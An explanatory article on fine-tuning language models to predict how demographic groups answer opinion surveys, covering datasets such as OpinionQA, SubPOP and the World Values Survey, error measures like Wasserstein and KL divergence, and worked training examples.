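# Fine-tuning language models on survey response distributions to predict group opinions

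## What does it mean to predict a group's opinions?

Opinion surveys report what share of a group chose each answer to a question. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can learn to predict these shares. Researchers take a model already trained on a great deal of text and train it further on published survey results. Given a new question and a description of a group, the model can then estimate what share of the group would choose each answer. Much of this work uses American polls, especially those of the Pew Research Center.

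Suppose a pollster asks Americans aged 65 and over how much they trust their local newspaper, and offers four answers: A. A great deal, B. A fair amount, C. Not much, D. Not at all. Of those who reply, 40% choose A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D. These proportions are the group's response distribution. The model receives the question, the options and the description "aged 65 and over", and has to predict these proportions as closely as possible.

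The newspaper figures are invented, but real survey questions look much the same. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, reproduces a Pew question about how much priority the federal government should give to education spending. An increase was a top priority for 53.8% of respondents, important but not a top priority for 34.0%, and a lower priority for 8.2%, while 3.9% opposed it. No single option is the correct answer, so a prediction can only be closer to or further from the survey's figures, which are themselves estimates from a sample.

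### From answer letters to a predicted distribution

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or fragment of a word, that could come next. To obtain a survey prediction, researchers format the question as a multiple-choice item ending in "Answer:" and read the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. Other tokens also receive some probability, so researchers divide each letter's probability by the total for the four letters. If the letters receive 0.08, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.32, which add up to 0.80, the rescaled figures are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. These rescaled first-token probabilities are the predicted response distribution. A single pass through the model produces the whole distribution, so researchers don't have to sample answers and count them.

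*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) gives the same step as a formula: pᵢ = exp(tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ). Here tᵢ is the model's raw score for the label of option i, and the sum includes only the answer options.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) give a real example in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, the source of the method used in much of the later work. They gave text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, a description of a Democrat and then asked how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The log probabilities for answers A to D were −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Exponentiating and rescaling these gives 55% for "a great deal", 45% for "a fair amount", and about two in a million for the other two options combined. They excluded "Refused" from this calculation because it has no place on a scale from much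 to little, and compared refusals separately.

*My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities badly misrepresent the answers written by instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow users' requests. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, so *Survey Response Generation* (2025) reads the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning.

Researchers can also get a distribution from a model without using its letter probabilities. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) asks a model to write out the distribution, for instance [0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05] for a question about trust in vaccines, or samples five single answers and counts them. The mismatch between letter and text probably matters little for a model fine-tuned on letter probabilities, since nobody reads any text after the letter. But it matters a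 good deal when comparing such a model with an ordinary chatbot, whose letter probabilities may be less accurate than the percentages it writes out.

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Here each example pairs a survey question and a group with the share of that group that chose each answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to shrink the gap between the predicted and surveyed shares, usually measured by KL divergence (defined below). Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

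LoRA replaces a layer's weight matrix W₀, which has d rows and k columns, with W = W₀ + sAB (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *Aplaud*). Here s is a fixed scaling factor, A has d rows and only r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. Training changes only A and B. If d and k are both 4,096, W₀ contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, the setting Suh and colleagues chose, A and B together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. By convention B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

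### Three measures of error

If the model predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for the older Americans in the newspaper example, it reverses the group's pattern of answers.

The Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, measures how much probability must move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn the prediction into the human distribution. Moving 0.3 from D to A covers three steps and contributes 0.9. Moving 0.1 from C to B adds 0.1, for a distance of 1.0 scale steps. Running totals give the same figure. The human shares accumulate to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 and the predicted shares to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the differences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 add up to 1.0. Santurkar and colleagues divide by N − 1, where N is the number of options, because that is the largest distance the scale allows. With four options, the result is 0.33. A published distance is hard to interpret without knowing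 whether it was divided by N − 1.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from human to model is Σ hᵢ ln(hᵢ/mᵢ), where hᵢ is the human share for option i and mᵢ is the model's. In the example, this is 0.4 ln 4 + 0.3 ln 1.5 + 0.2 ln 0.667 + 0.1 ln 0.25 = 0.456 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Option A contributes most to the divergence because the group chose it often and the model gave it little probability. If the model had given A zero probability, the divergence would be infinite.

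The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric in the two distributions. It averages them, which here gives 0.25 for every option, and computes the KL divergence from each distribution to that average. The mean of the two results is 0.106 nats, or 0.154 with base-2 logarithms. Many papers report one minus this value so that higher is better, and some software returns the square root. The same bad prediction can therefore be reported as 0.89, 0.85 or, with the square root, 0.61.

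Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because KL and Jensen-Shannon don't account for the order of the options. If every respondent answers "a great deal", a model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is surely less wrong than one that puts it all on "not at all", yet the KL divergence is infinite for both. But the options for some questions, such as party or religion, have no natural order. The Wasserstein distance then requires numbering them arbitrarily, while KL can be used unchanged.

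A simpler score would be accuracy on the top answer, meaning whether the option with the highest predicted share is the one the group chose most. The table lists this score and the three measures for the back-to-front prediction and two others. The human shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in all three cases.

| Predicted shares, A to D | Top answer right? | Wasserstein, in steps (divided by 3) | KL, human to model (nats) | Jensen-Shannon (nats) |
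|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | No | 1.00 (0.33) | 0.456 | 0.106 |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | No | 0.10 (0.03) | 0.029 | 0.007 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | Yes | 0.94 (0.31) | 1.495 | 0.221 |

The prediction in the middle row is excellent but fails the accuracy test because it swaps two options ten points apart. The one in the bottom row passes, although it wrongly shows older Americans as almost unanimous. Suh and colleagues saw this problem when they tested Modular Pluralism, a method that combines several models, each fine-tuned on the writing of a different community. On OpinionQA, the set of Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues compiled, it got the top answer wrong 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for plain prompting. But its average Wasserstein distance was 0.285, which is worse than the 0.178 from guessing equal shares for every option.

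### Why anyone trains for this

Survey researchers want to predict a group's opinions because fieldwork is slow and expensive, and a bad question is expensive to fix once fieldwork has begun. Suh and colleagues want to use predictions to pilot a draft questionnaire, identify groups that will need extra respondents, and test the analysis before the data come in. They say the model should not replace human participants. Jo has a more ambitious use in mind, in which predictions would tell a California voter, without extensive polling, how a ballot measure will fare. These uses need very different levels of accuracy. A prediction that is off by ten points can still show a questionnaire designer that nearly everybody will pick the same option, but an error that large usually makes a ballot forecast worthless.

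The other reason comes from AI alignment, the research field concerned with making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. People's values differ, so researchers have to ask whose values a system should follow. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes three ways a model could be "pluralistic". Under Overton pluralism, named after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion, the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. Under steerable pluralism, it takes on a particular perspective on request. Under distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a stated population does, so if 30% of a country holds a view, 30% of the model's answers express it. Distributional alignment means bringing a model's output probabilities into line with the population's.

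Predicting a named group's answers combines two of these ideas, because the prompt steers the model to a group and the output has to match the spread of opinion within that group.

Sorensen and colleagues saw problems with distributional pluralism as a general goal for AI systems. A model that matches how common each opinion is in a population will also express that population's harmful opinions in proportion, and a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match. Neither problem matters much for a survey predictor, because its user specifies the group and a pollster wants to know if a fifth of that group holds a harmful opinion. In early 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no training procedure aimed explicitly at distributional calibration. They suggested training on survey data as one promising approach, but said it was unclear how well the result would generalize to new questions.

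### Models without survey training: the 2023 findings and after

Santurkar and colleagues had by then measured how far existing models were from any such match. They ran 1,498 Pew questions through nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all since replaced by newer ones. The models had between 350 million and 178 billion parameters (weights). Some were base models, trained only to continue internet text. Others had further training on human feedback or demonstrations, meant to make them more helpful and better behaved. The score was one minus the rescaled Wasserstein distance, so the back-to-front prediction above would get 0.67.

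When the prompt named no group, every model was further from the opinions of the American public as a whole than any of the 60 demographic groups in the data was. For most models, this gap was comparable to the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Feedback training tended to widen the models' gap with the public. The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's feedback-tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-off people. All of the models were poor at matching the opinions of Americans over 65 and the widowed.

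One problem was that text-davinci-003 concentrated its answers too heavily. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, even where real Democrats or liberals disagreed among themselves, and it gave Joe Biden a similarly high approval rating. Describing the group in the prompt helped only somewhat. In a test on 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, using the best of three prompt styles for each question, most models moved somewhat closer to the described group's opinions, but they still matched some groups better than others.

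The over-concentration persists, at least in the models researchers have since checked. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to draw answers from distributions spelled out in the prompt. They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between shares (0.4 for the back-to-front prediction). The average error was higher in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version of all three models: 0.34 against 0.19 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.45 against 0.20 for Mistral-7B and 0.54 against 0.20 for Qwen2.5-7B. According to its public description, the Mistral model had no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the 2023 suspicion that this technique was to blame looks too narrow. The base models weren't good at the task either, and all three failed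 on both of the five-option targets.

In the same study, Jang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with 100 demographic profiles, one at a time, on 100 OpinionQA questions and pooled the answers. The total variation distance from Pew's figures was 0.46. When they instead asked the model once, without profiles, to write down how the public had answered, the distance was 0.22. Much of what looked like ignorance of public opinion in the earlier tests may therefore have come from the method used to elicit answers, though a distance of 0.22 still means that more than a fifth of the probability is on the wrong options.

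Further training can repair some of the damage. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families on more than 40 data sources in which many answers are valid, and report better distributional alignment on held-out datasets. Jo trained a small instruction-tuned model, Llama-3.2 1B, on OpinionQA itself. Its average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on test questions afterwards. Jo also tried a simpler remedy, a single "temperature" setting that flattens all the model's probabilities by the same factor, and this alone reduced the average to 0.17. Making the model less confident could therefore achieve more than half of the gain, while the rest required adjustments that differ from one question to the next.

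### Individuals, and opinions of a model's own

Even a perfect prediction of a group's distribution of answers predicts its individual members poorly. If all we know about a respondent is that they are over 65, the best guess is A, which is wrong six times in ten. Guessing A for every member would also make the group look unanimous. That prediction has a Wasserstein distance of 1.0 steps from the true distribution, the same as the back-to-front prediction.

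Research on individuals therefore uses different inputs and scores. Li and colleagues predict a person's answers to new questions from that person's earlier answers, using a shared LoRA adapter with a small correction for each person. *Survey Response Generation* scores individual answers against the performance of a well-tuned conventional statistical model, and scores groups separately after aggregating the individual answers. Simulated individuals can be used for tasks that a group distribution can't, such as filling in a respondent's missing answers. But predicting individuals well is not evidence that a model will predict groups well, or the reverse.

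Fine-tuning a model on survey response distributions does not give it political views. Santurkar and colleagues say that by a model's "opinions" they mean those of the people whose text and feedback shaped it. They also warn against treating their scores as a target to maximise, partly because no model can match Democrats and Republicans on abortion at the same time. That conflict applies to a model's default answers. When the prompt names the group, the same model can give an option a probability of 0.4 for one group and 0.1 for another, and both predictions can be right.

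Fine-tuning a model to predict group opinions may also change how it responds when a prompt mentions no group, which is a reason for caution about using it as a general assistant. Jo fine-tuned the same small model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which also record how a hundred people split on a question, and found that the model lost its ability to write creatively.

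## Which surveys supply the training data?

Researchers in this field mostly reuse the published files of a few large surveys. Much of the American data comes from Pew's American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 US adults. According to Santurkar and colleagues, Pew invites a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's address list, pays participants, and reaches those without internet access by phone or lends them a tablet. Each survey, called a wave, has roughly a hundred questions, usually on one main topic such as guns or trust in science. Pew runs about 20 waves a year. By April 2026 it had reached wave 192, in which 5,103 of the 5,898 sampled panelists replied, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*.

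The panel is carefully sampled but still misses people. The address list may cover as much as 98% of the population, though Pew Research Center cites studies that put the figure in the low 90s. Many of those invited never join. In a summer 2019 wave, 72% of the sampled panelists responded, but the response rate was 5.1% once people who had ignored the original invitation or since left the panel were counted. Santurkar and colleagues report that the panel has also had trouble with social desirability bias, respondents' tendency to give answers that make them look good. A model trained on these files will reproduce such errors, and testing it on the same panel can't reveal them.

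### The two versions of OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 survey waves that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 questions and covers 60 groups, each defined by a single trait such as age, marital status or how often people attend religious services.

The test of whether prompts could steer a model towards a group used a smaller version of the dataset, with 500 questions on which the groups often disagree. It has 22 groups from eight traits: region, education, gender, race or ethnicity, income, party, ideology and religion. The only income groups are people earning under $30,000 and people earning $100,000 or more. The only education groups are people who did not finish high school and people who graduated from college, including those with some postgraduate study. The five religious groups are Protestants, Jews, Hindus, Muslims and atheists. There are no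 age groups and no group for Catholics.

Later papers often mean this smaller version when they write "OpinionQA". Suh and colleagues describe it as roughly 500 questions from 14 waves, and their per-wave counts add up to 494. Only the wave on automation and driverless cars was left out, perhaps because the groups seldom disagreed about those topics.

The 500-question set tests better than the full 1,498 whether a model distinguishes between groups, because its questions were selected for disagreement. When all groups answer a question alike, a model can ignore the group in the prompt and still score well, and the selection removes many such questions. But average errors on the two sets aren't comparable, and the error on the smaller set is probably a poor guide to accuracy on routine questions on which Americans mostly agree.

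### Other surveys, at home and abroad

The General Social Survey is a separate American survey that NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run since 1972. Its questions cover, for example, confidence in the people running the military and belief in life after death. Suh and colleagues took 133 questions from its 2022 edition and used them only for testing. Pew and NORC both aim to represent US adults, but their surveys differ in samples, wording and weighting. A model that had learned only patterns specific to Pew's questionnaires should therefore do worse on NORC's.

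The 133 General Social Survey questions cover a narrow range of topics. Suh and colleagues plotted all their questions by similarity of meaning, using embeddings (lists of numbers that a model computes from a text). The 133 questions fell into small clusters instead of spreading evenly over the area that Pew's questions covered.

The World Values Survey is the usual source for comparisons between countries. Its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered family, religion, trust, politics and ethics. *WorldValuesBench* (2024) reports 94,728 participants in 64 countries or territories and 290 questions, the first 259 of which fall into 12 subject categories. Researchers have turned this wave into several datasets that work quite differently.

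WorldValuesBench separates questions about values from questions about the respondent. A model receives demographic attributes and must answer a value question with a rating. Because the attributes can be combined, researchers can test predictions for people with a certain education level in a certain kind of place, which a dataset of single-trait groups doesn't allow. The full benchmark is large, so *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a small official subset with 36 value questions and three attributes: continent, residential area and education level.

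*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats each country as one group. It uses the first 259 questions and the 65 countries with more than 1,000 respondents, a cutoff that excluded only Northern Ireland. In Andorra, for example, 15.16% of respondents were very interested in politics, 29.02% somewhat, 28.31% not very and 27.51% not at all. Respondents answered in many languages, but the model receives only the English questionnaire or, in a second version of the dataset, the Chinese one. Cao and colleagues used GLM-4, a language model, to translate questions missing from the Chinese questionnaire.

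Cao and colleagues train on only part of this data, 150 questions in 46 countries. This gives 6,841 question-country pairs, because some countries lack results for some questions. They use 35 questions on religious and ethical values for validation, which checks the model during development. They test on the remaining questions and on two groups of countries left out of training, eight in Africa and eleven with a medium GDP. Nigeria and Morocco are in both groups, so the two country tests overlap.

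GlobalOpinionQA, the dataset from *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), combines questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, which also polls many countries. The dataset's groups are again countries. Cao and colleagues used only the Pew questions as their unseen survey, because a model trained on the World Values Survey may already have been trained on the other questions. The Pew questions would be a less reliable test for a model trained on SubPOP, the dataset built by Suh and colleagues, because two of SubPOP's waves are the American parts of the Global Attitudes Survey for 2022 and 2023.

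### How SubPOP was built

Suh and colleagues wanted far more training questions than the 500 in OpinionQA, which they wanted to keep for testing. They started with waves 61 to 132 of the American Trends Panel and removed the two in that range that OpinionQA uses, along with waves whose data were unavailable or lacked a trait they needed. Wave 63, for example, doesn't record political ideology. This left 53 waves, numbered between 68 and 131.

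They then removed three kinds of question:

- Questions with more than ten answer options. This rules out a scale from 0 to 10, which has eleven.
- Questions whose answers Pew had redacted.
- Questions that depend on an earlier answer, such as one about how strongly people support the party they have just named. Only some respondents get such a question, so the answers don't describe the whole group.

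For the General Social Survey, they also excluded questions whose answer follows from the group itself, such as which party Republicans support, because these would not test the model.

The remaining questions needed editing because Pew wrote them for people working through a questionnaire. Many belong to a battery, a set of items that share a stem and answer options. In the data file, one item is written as "A cross // Do you have any of the following for spiritual purposes?" Suh and colleagues had GPT-4o edit the questions, giving it a few examples of good edits and telling it to change as little as possible and leave the answer options alone. The cross item became "Do you have a cross for spiritual purposes?" In another example, the edit removes the opening words "On a different subject", which make no sense when the model is given only one question. Santurkar and colleagues had made similar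 edits for OpinionQA, including rewriting each item in a list as a complete question.

The people whose answers serve as the target saw the questions before these changes, so the model learns to match answers to a slightly different question from the one it is given. Someone who ticks off a list of religious objects may answer differently from someone asked about a cross alone.

After the editing, 3,229 questions remained. For each one, Suh and colleagues calculated the response distribution of each of the 22 groups used in the smaller OpinionQA, which makes 71,038 possible question-group pairs, or "70K" in their summary. The table compares this with the other datasets. Its pair counts are questions multiplied by groups, except in the last row, where Cao and colleagues report the actual number.

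| Dataset | Questions | Groups | Question-group pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, full | 1,498 | 60 | about 90,000 |
| OpinionQA, contentious questions | about 500 | 22 | about 11,000 |
| SubPOP, training | 3,229 | 22 | about 71,000 |
| SubPOP, test (General Social Survey) | 133 | 22 | about 2,900 |
| World Values Survey, training part of Cao and colleagues | 150 | 46 | 6,841 |

Suh and colleagues' claim that SubPOP is 6.5 times larger than earlier datasets holds for the smaller version of OpinionQA but not for the full version. SubPOP has only about twice as many questions as the full version, and fewer pairs. Its main advantage is that its questions cover more than 20 topics that OpinionQA lacks. Access is free, but according to the *Dataset Card for SubPOP*, users must agree to use the data only for research or for personal, non-commercial purposes.

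### Putting the answer options in order

Scoring with the Wasserstein distance requires a position on a scale for every answer option. Santurkar and colleagues based these positions on the order of the options in Pew's questionnaires, so "major reason", "minor reason" and "not a reason" become 1, 2 and 3.

Some questions list a middle option last. For example, one Pew question asks whether economic conditions are helping or hurting white people, and its options are "helping a lot", "helping a little", "hurting a little", "hurting a lot" and "neither helping nor hurting". Santurkar and colleagues give such an option the average value of the others, here 2.5, so it is equally far from both ends. Numbering the options from 1 to 5 would put "neither" next to "hurting a lot" and farthest from "helping a lot".

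SubPOP provides ordinal positions for the answer options only in its 133 test questions. The training questions don't need them because the training loss, KL divergence, ignores the order of the options.

### From respondents to shares

Pew publishes a record for each respondent, with their answers, their traits and a weight that determines how much they count. Some kinds of people are easier to recruit than others, so a raw sample contains too many of them. After each wave, Pew brings the sample closer to the makeup of the population by giving larger weights to people from under-represented groups and smaller weights to people from over-represented ones.

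Suppose n members of a group answered a question, and person i gave answer xᵢ and has weight wᵢ. The share of the group that chose answer a is then

share(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[xᵢ = a] / Σᵢ wᵢ

where both sums run over the n people and 1[xᵢ = a] equals 1 if person i chose a and 0 otherwise. In words, the formula adds up the weights of everyone who chose the answer and divides by the weights of everyone who replied. If all weights are equal, it gives the ordinary percentage.

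In an invented sample of ten people aged 65 and over, six are college graduates and four are not. Because the sample has too many graduates, each graduate has a weight of 0.5 and each non-graduate a weight of 1.75. When asked how much they trust their local newspaper, four graduates and one non-graduate answer "a great deal". That is 50% of the sample without weights, but (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.75) / 10, or 37.5%, with them. A model trained on the unweighted figure would learn to overstate older people's trust in their local newspaper.

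Weights can correct only for traits the pollster has measured. If people who distrust institutions refuse to join survey panels, and differ in no other recorded way from those who do join, weighting cannot correct for their absence. Because the weights are meant to make the whole sample resemble the country, they may not make a small group within it, such as the Hindus in a single wave, resemble that group nationally.

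The last step is to write the group into the prompt. Suh and colleagues use a format from Santurkar and colleagues in which the group appears as the answer to an earlier survey question. For people in the Northeast, the prompt starts with a question about which part of the United States "you" live in, followed by the answer, Northeast. Next come an instruction to keep this answer in mind and the actual question with its lettered options. This prompt and the weighted shares form one training pair.

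### What a training pair leaves out

Converting thousands of individual records into response shares makes the data compact and easy to train on, but discards much of the survey's information.

The biggest loss is the connection between one person's answers to different questions. If half of all Democrats support one policy and half support another, the two halves could be the same people or have no one in common. Both cases produce the same training pairs, so a model can't learn from them which is true. Finding out how many Democrats support both policies requires the original records.

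Some patterns across questions survive the conversion, such as whether the most religious groups also respect authority the most, but models can still get these wrong. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of imitating ten groups on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. One was to tell a language model, phi-3, which group to answer as. The other was to use OpinionGPT, which had been fine-tuned separately on each group's Reddit posts. OpinionGPT came closer to the real answers on individual questions, but the prompted model was slightly better at reproducing the correlations between questions, and neither was close to the human pattern. A good average score on single questions therefore doesn't guarantee accurate correlations between them. Models trained on SubPOP may behave differently, since OpinionGPT had no training on survey distributions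 and correlations across ten groups are rather noisy.

SubPOP also leaves out combinations of traits. It has shares for women, Black Americans and Republicans, but none for Black Republican women. This was a choice, since Pew's files contain the information and Suh and colleagues point out that finer groups are possible, though each would have fewer respondents. The single-trait groups also overlap heavily. A white Protestant man in the South who votes Republican counts towards at least five of the 22 groups, and more if his income, education or ideology is on the list. The 71,000 pairs therefore contain much less independent information than 71,000 independent pairs would.

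Each training pair also omits the other questions in the survey. Pew warns that earlier questions can influence the answers to later ones. A question about the economy, for example, may get gloomier answers after ten questions about debt. The model can't learn such effects without the earlier questions, so they add unexplained variation to the target shares.

The prompt also has no survey date. One of the questions in the instructions for GPT-4o asks whether the news for Donald Trump has been good or bad over "the past couple of weeks", and the edited version keeps that phrase without specifying which weeks. Each record in SubPOP includes the original question ID, which may allow a researcher to trace the survey wave.

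SubPOP's training waves start in June 2020, and many of them deal with the pandemic, the 2020 election and the Biden administration. Of the 494 contentious OpinionQA questions, 415 come from waves that Pew ran between 2017 and 2019. The model therefore mostly trains on newer opinions and predicts older ones. A pollster would want the reverse, and a good score on OpinionQA is only indirect evidence that the model can do it.

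A pair also doesn't record how many people answered. In wave 82, which had 2,596 respondents, Suh and colleagues list white Americans as 66.1% of the sample and Muslims as 0.7%, which would be roughly 1,700 and 18 people. The two groups' answer shares look equally exact in the training data, but the shares for Muslims are far less reliable.

The datasets also differ in how they treat people who don't give a substantive answer. In SubPOP, "Refused" is one of the lettered options in the prompt, and the released files also list the refusal rate separately. Cao and colleagues drop "refuse to answer" and "not applicable" because few people chose them. Dropping refusals usually makes little difference, but dropping "not sure" or "don't know" can change a result greatly. Pew asked how well the designers of artificial intelligence take account of the views of Asian adults. Among white respondents,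 29% said "very well" or "somewhat well", about half said they were not sure, and 0.8% refused to answer. Leaving out those who were unsure or refused raises the 29% to 59%, which makes it look as if most white respondents approved.

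## How is a model trained to output a response distribution?

During training, the model predicts the response shares for each batch of survey questions, and an algorithm called an optimiser then slightly changes the model's weights to reduce the loss, which measures the error in those predictions.

### One training step

Cao and colleagues end their prompt with "my answer would be (", so that an option letter should come next. For the newspaper question and Americans aged 65 and over, suppose the model's raw scores, or logits, for A to D are 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.39. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the total, which gives predicted shares of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

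The surveyed shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the KL divergence is 0.456 nats. To reduce it, the optimiser needs the gradient, which states how the loss responds to a small change in each logit. With tᵢ for the logits, mᵢ for the predicted shares and hᵢ for the human shares, the loss is

L = Σᵢ hᵢ ln hᵢ − Σᵢ hᵢ ln mᵢ

The first sum depends only on the survey, so training can't change it. Under the softmax, ln mᵢ equals tᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(tⱼ). Since the human shares add up to one, this gives

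L = constant − Σᵢ hᵢtᵢ + ln Σⱼ exp(tⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to the logit of option k leaves

∂L/∂tₖ = exp(tₖ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ) − hₖ = mₖ − hₖ

So the gradient on each logit is the predicted share minus the human share. For the newspaper question, the gradients for A to D are −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so it raises A's logit the most and lowers D's the most. If it could change the logits directly, subtracting the gradient once would move the prediction to about 0.15, 0.24, 0.29 and 0.32, and the KL divergence would fall to 0.277. The gradient reaches zero only when every predicted share equals the human share.

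A network produces the logits, and an algorithm called backpropagation converts the four numbers into a gradient for every trainable weight. Suh and colleagues add LoRA matrices only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, which combine information from different places in the prompt. Llama-2-7B has 32 such layers, so training adjusts about 4.2 million weights, compared with nearly 7 billion in the full model. Each step averages the gradient over 256 question-group pairs, so one pass through SubPOP takes about 280 steps. All the pairs share the same weights, so a change that improves the prediction for older Americans and newspapers also shifts the predictions for other groups and questions. Without this sharing, training could not improve predictions for questions outside the training data.

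Cao and colleagues compute the softmax in their loss over only the letters of the answer options, so the loss doesn't directly reward the model for preferring those letters to other tokens. A loss computed over the whole vocabulary would contain an extra term, −ln S, where S is the letters' total probability. This term is 0.22 when S is 0.80 and zero only when S is 1. Users who rescale the letter probabilities anyway will hardly notice the difference, but it can affect comparisons between losses.

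Suh and colleagues use the forward KL divergence, from human to model, because it penalises a model most for missing common answers. The reverse divergence, Σ mᵢ ln(mᵢ/hᵢ), mainly penalises probability placed on answers that few people choose. For the prediction that makes older Americans almost unanimous (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the forward divergence is 1.495 and the reverse is 0.772. Both are zero for a perfect prediction, but when a model can't match the human distributions exactly, the forward loss tends to make it spread probability across all the common answers, while the reverse loss may leave some of them with too little.

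### Shares, top answers or individual answers

Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with three kinds of target. The first was only the group's most popular answer. The second used 50 or 100 copies of each question, with answers assigned in proportion to their shares, so 50 copies of the newspaper question would have 20 As, 15 Bs, 10 Cs and 5 Ds. The third used the shares themselves. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance for each, where lower is better.

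| Training target | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Most popular answer | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| 50 copies per question | 0.110 | 0.130 |
| 100 copies per question | 0.107 | 0.123 |
| Explicit shares | 0.106 | 0.121 |

On OpinionQA, training on the most popular answer barely improves on prompting. This target assigns 100% to A in the newspaper question, so the gradient keeps raising A's probability even after it reaches the correct 40%. The model learns to estimate the chance that each option is the group's favourite, so an option that always comes second with 35% of the answers should receive a probability near zero.

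Training on copies works almost as well as training on explicit shares. On OpinionQA the gap is 0.004 with 50 copies and 0.001 with 100, and on the General Social Survey it is 0.009 and 0.002. Suh and colleagues put the rounding error at about 0.01 for 50 copies and 0.005 for 100. All four gaps are smaller than that, although the paper says they are larger. The stronger argument for explicit shares is efficiency, since one example replaces 50 or 100.

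The two targets perform alike because they have the same optimum. Suppose every member of a group gets the same prompt, and person i, with survey weight wᵢ, chose answer xᵢ. Training on individual answers minimises the average negative log probability of those answers, and collecting the people who gave the same answer turns this into a sum over shares:

−Σᵢ wᵢ ln m(xᵢ) / Σᵢ wᵢ = −Σₐ share(a) · ln m(a)

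The right-hand side is the cross-entropy between the group's shares and the prediction, and it is smallest when the two are equal. The gradients also match. In the newspaper example, someone who answered A contributes −0.9, +0.2, +0.3 and +0.4, while someone who answered D contributes +0.1, +0.2, +0.3 and −0.6. The average over the whole group is −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3, the same as before. A batch with only a few of these people gives a noisier estimate of this average.

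This equivalence fails if the prompt describes each respondent's age, party and income together, because the loss is then lowest when the model predicts the distribution for that combination of traits. The shares for "aged 65 and over" must then be computed by averaging the predictions over that group's members. Leaving out the survey weights also changes the target distribution. Training on individuals also gives large groups more influence. In the Pew wave with about 1,700 white respondents and 18 Muslims, the white group would count more than ninety times as much as the Muslim group, whereas SubPOP has one example per group for each question.

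*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) tests whether a model trained on individual answers learns to vary its answers as much as people do. The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models, from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, on people's answers to the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. They measured spread by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independently drawn answers are the same. For single-letter answers, this is the sum of the squared shares of each answer option. The ratio of the model's collision probability to the human one is 1 when the spread matches and above 1 when the model's answers are too concentrated. Three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough training data, all four came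 close to 1 on all three surveys, although the human figures were unweighted.

A wrong prediction can still have a ratio of 1. The reversed newspaper prediction does, because its collision probability is 0.30, the same as that of the real answers. But a model that matches the shares must also match the spread. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the human and model collision probabilities can differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from human to model, so a KL divergence of 0.01 limits the difference to 0.1. They also show that training on limited data can leave a model either too concentrated or too spread out, depending on the model and the dataset.

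*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the World Values Survey raised accuracy by 8.2 to 14.6 percentage points and reduced the Wasserstein distance in every run (from 0.69 to 0.55 for one version of Tulu 3, for example), but also narrowed the spread of the answers. The most accurate model, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, got 57.9% of answers right, but its answers had only half the spread of human answers.

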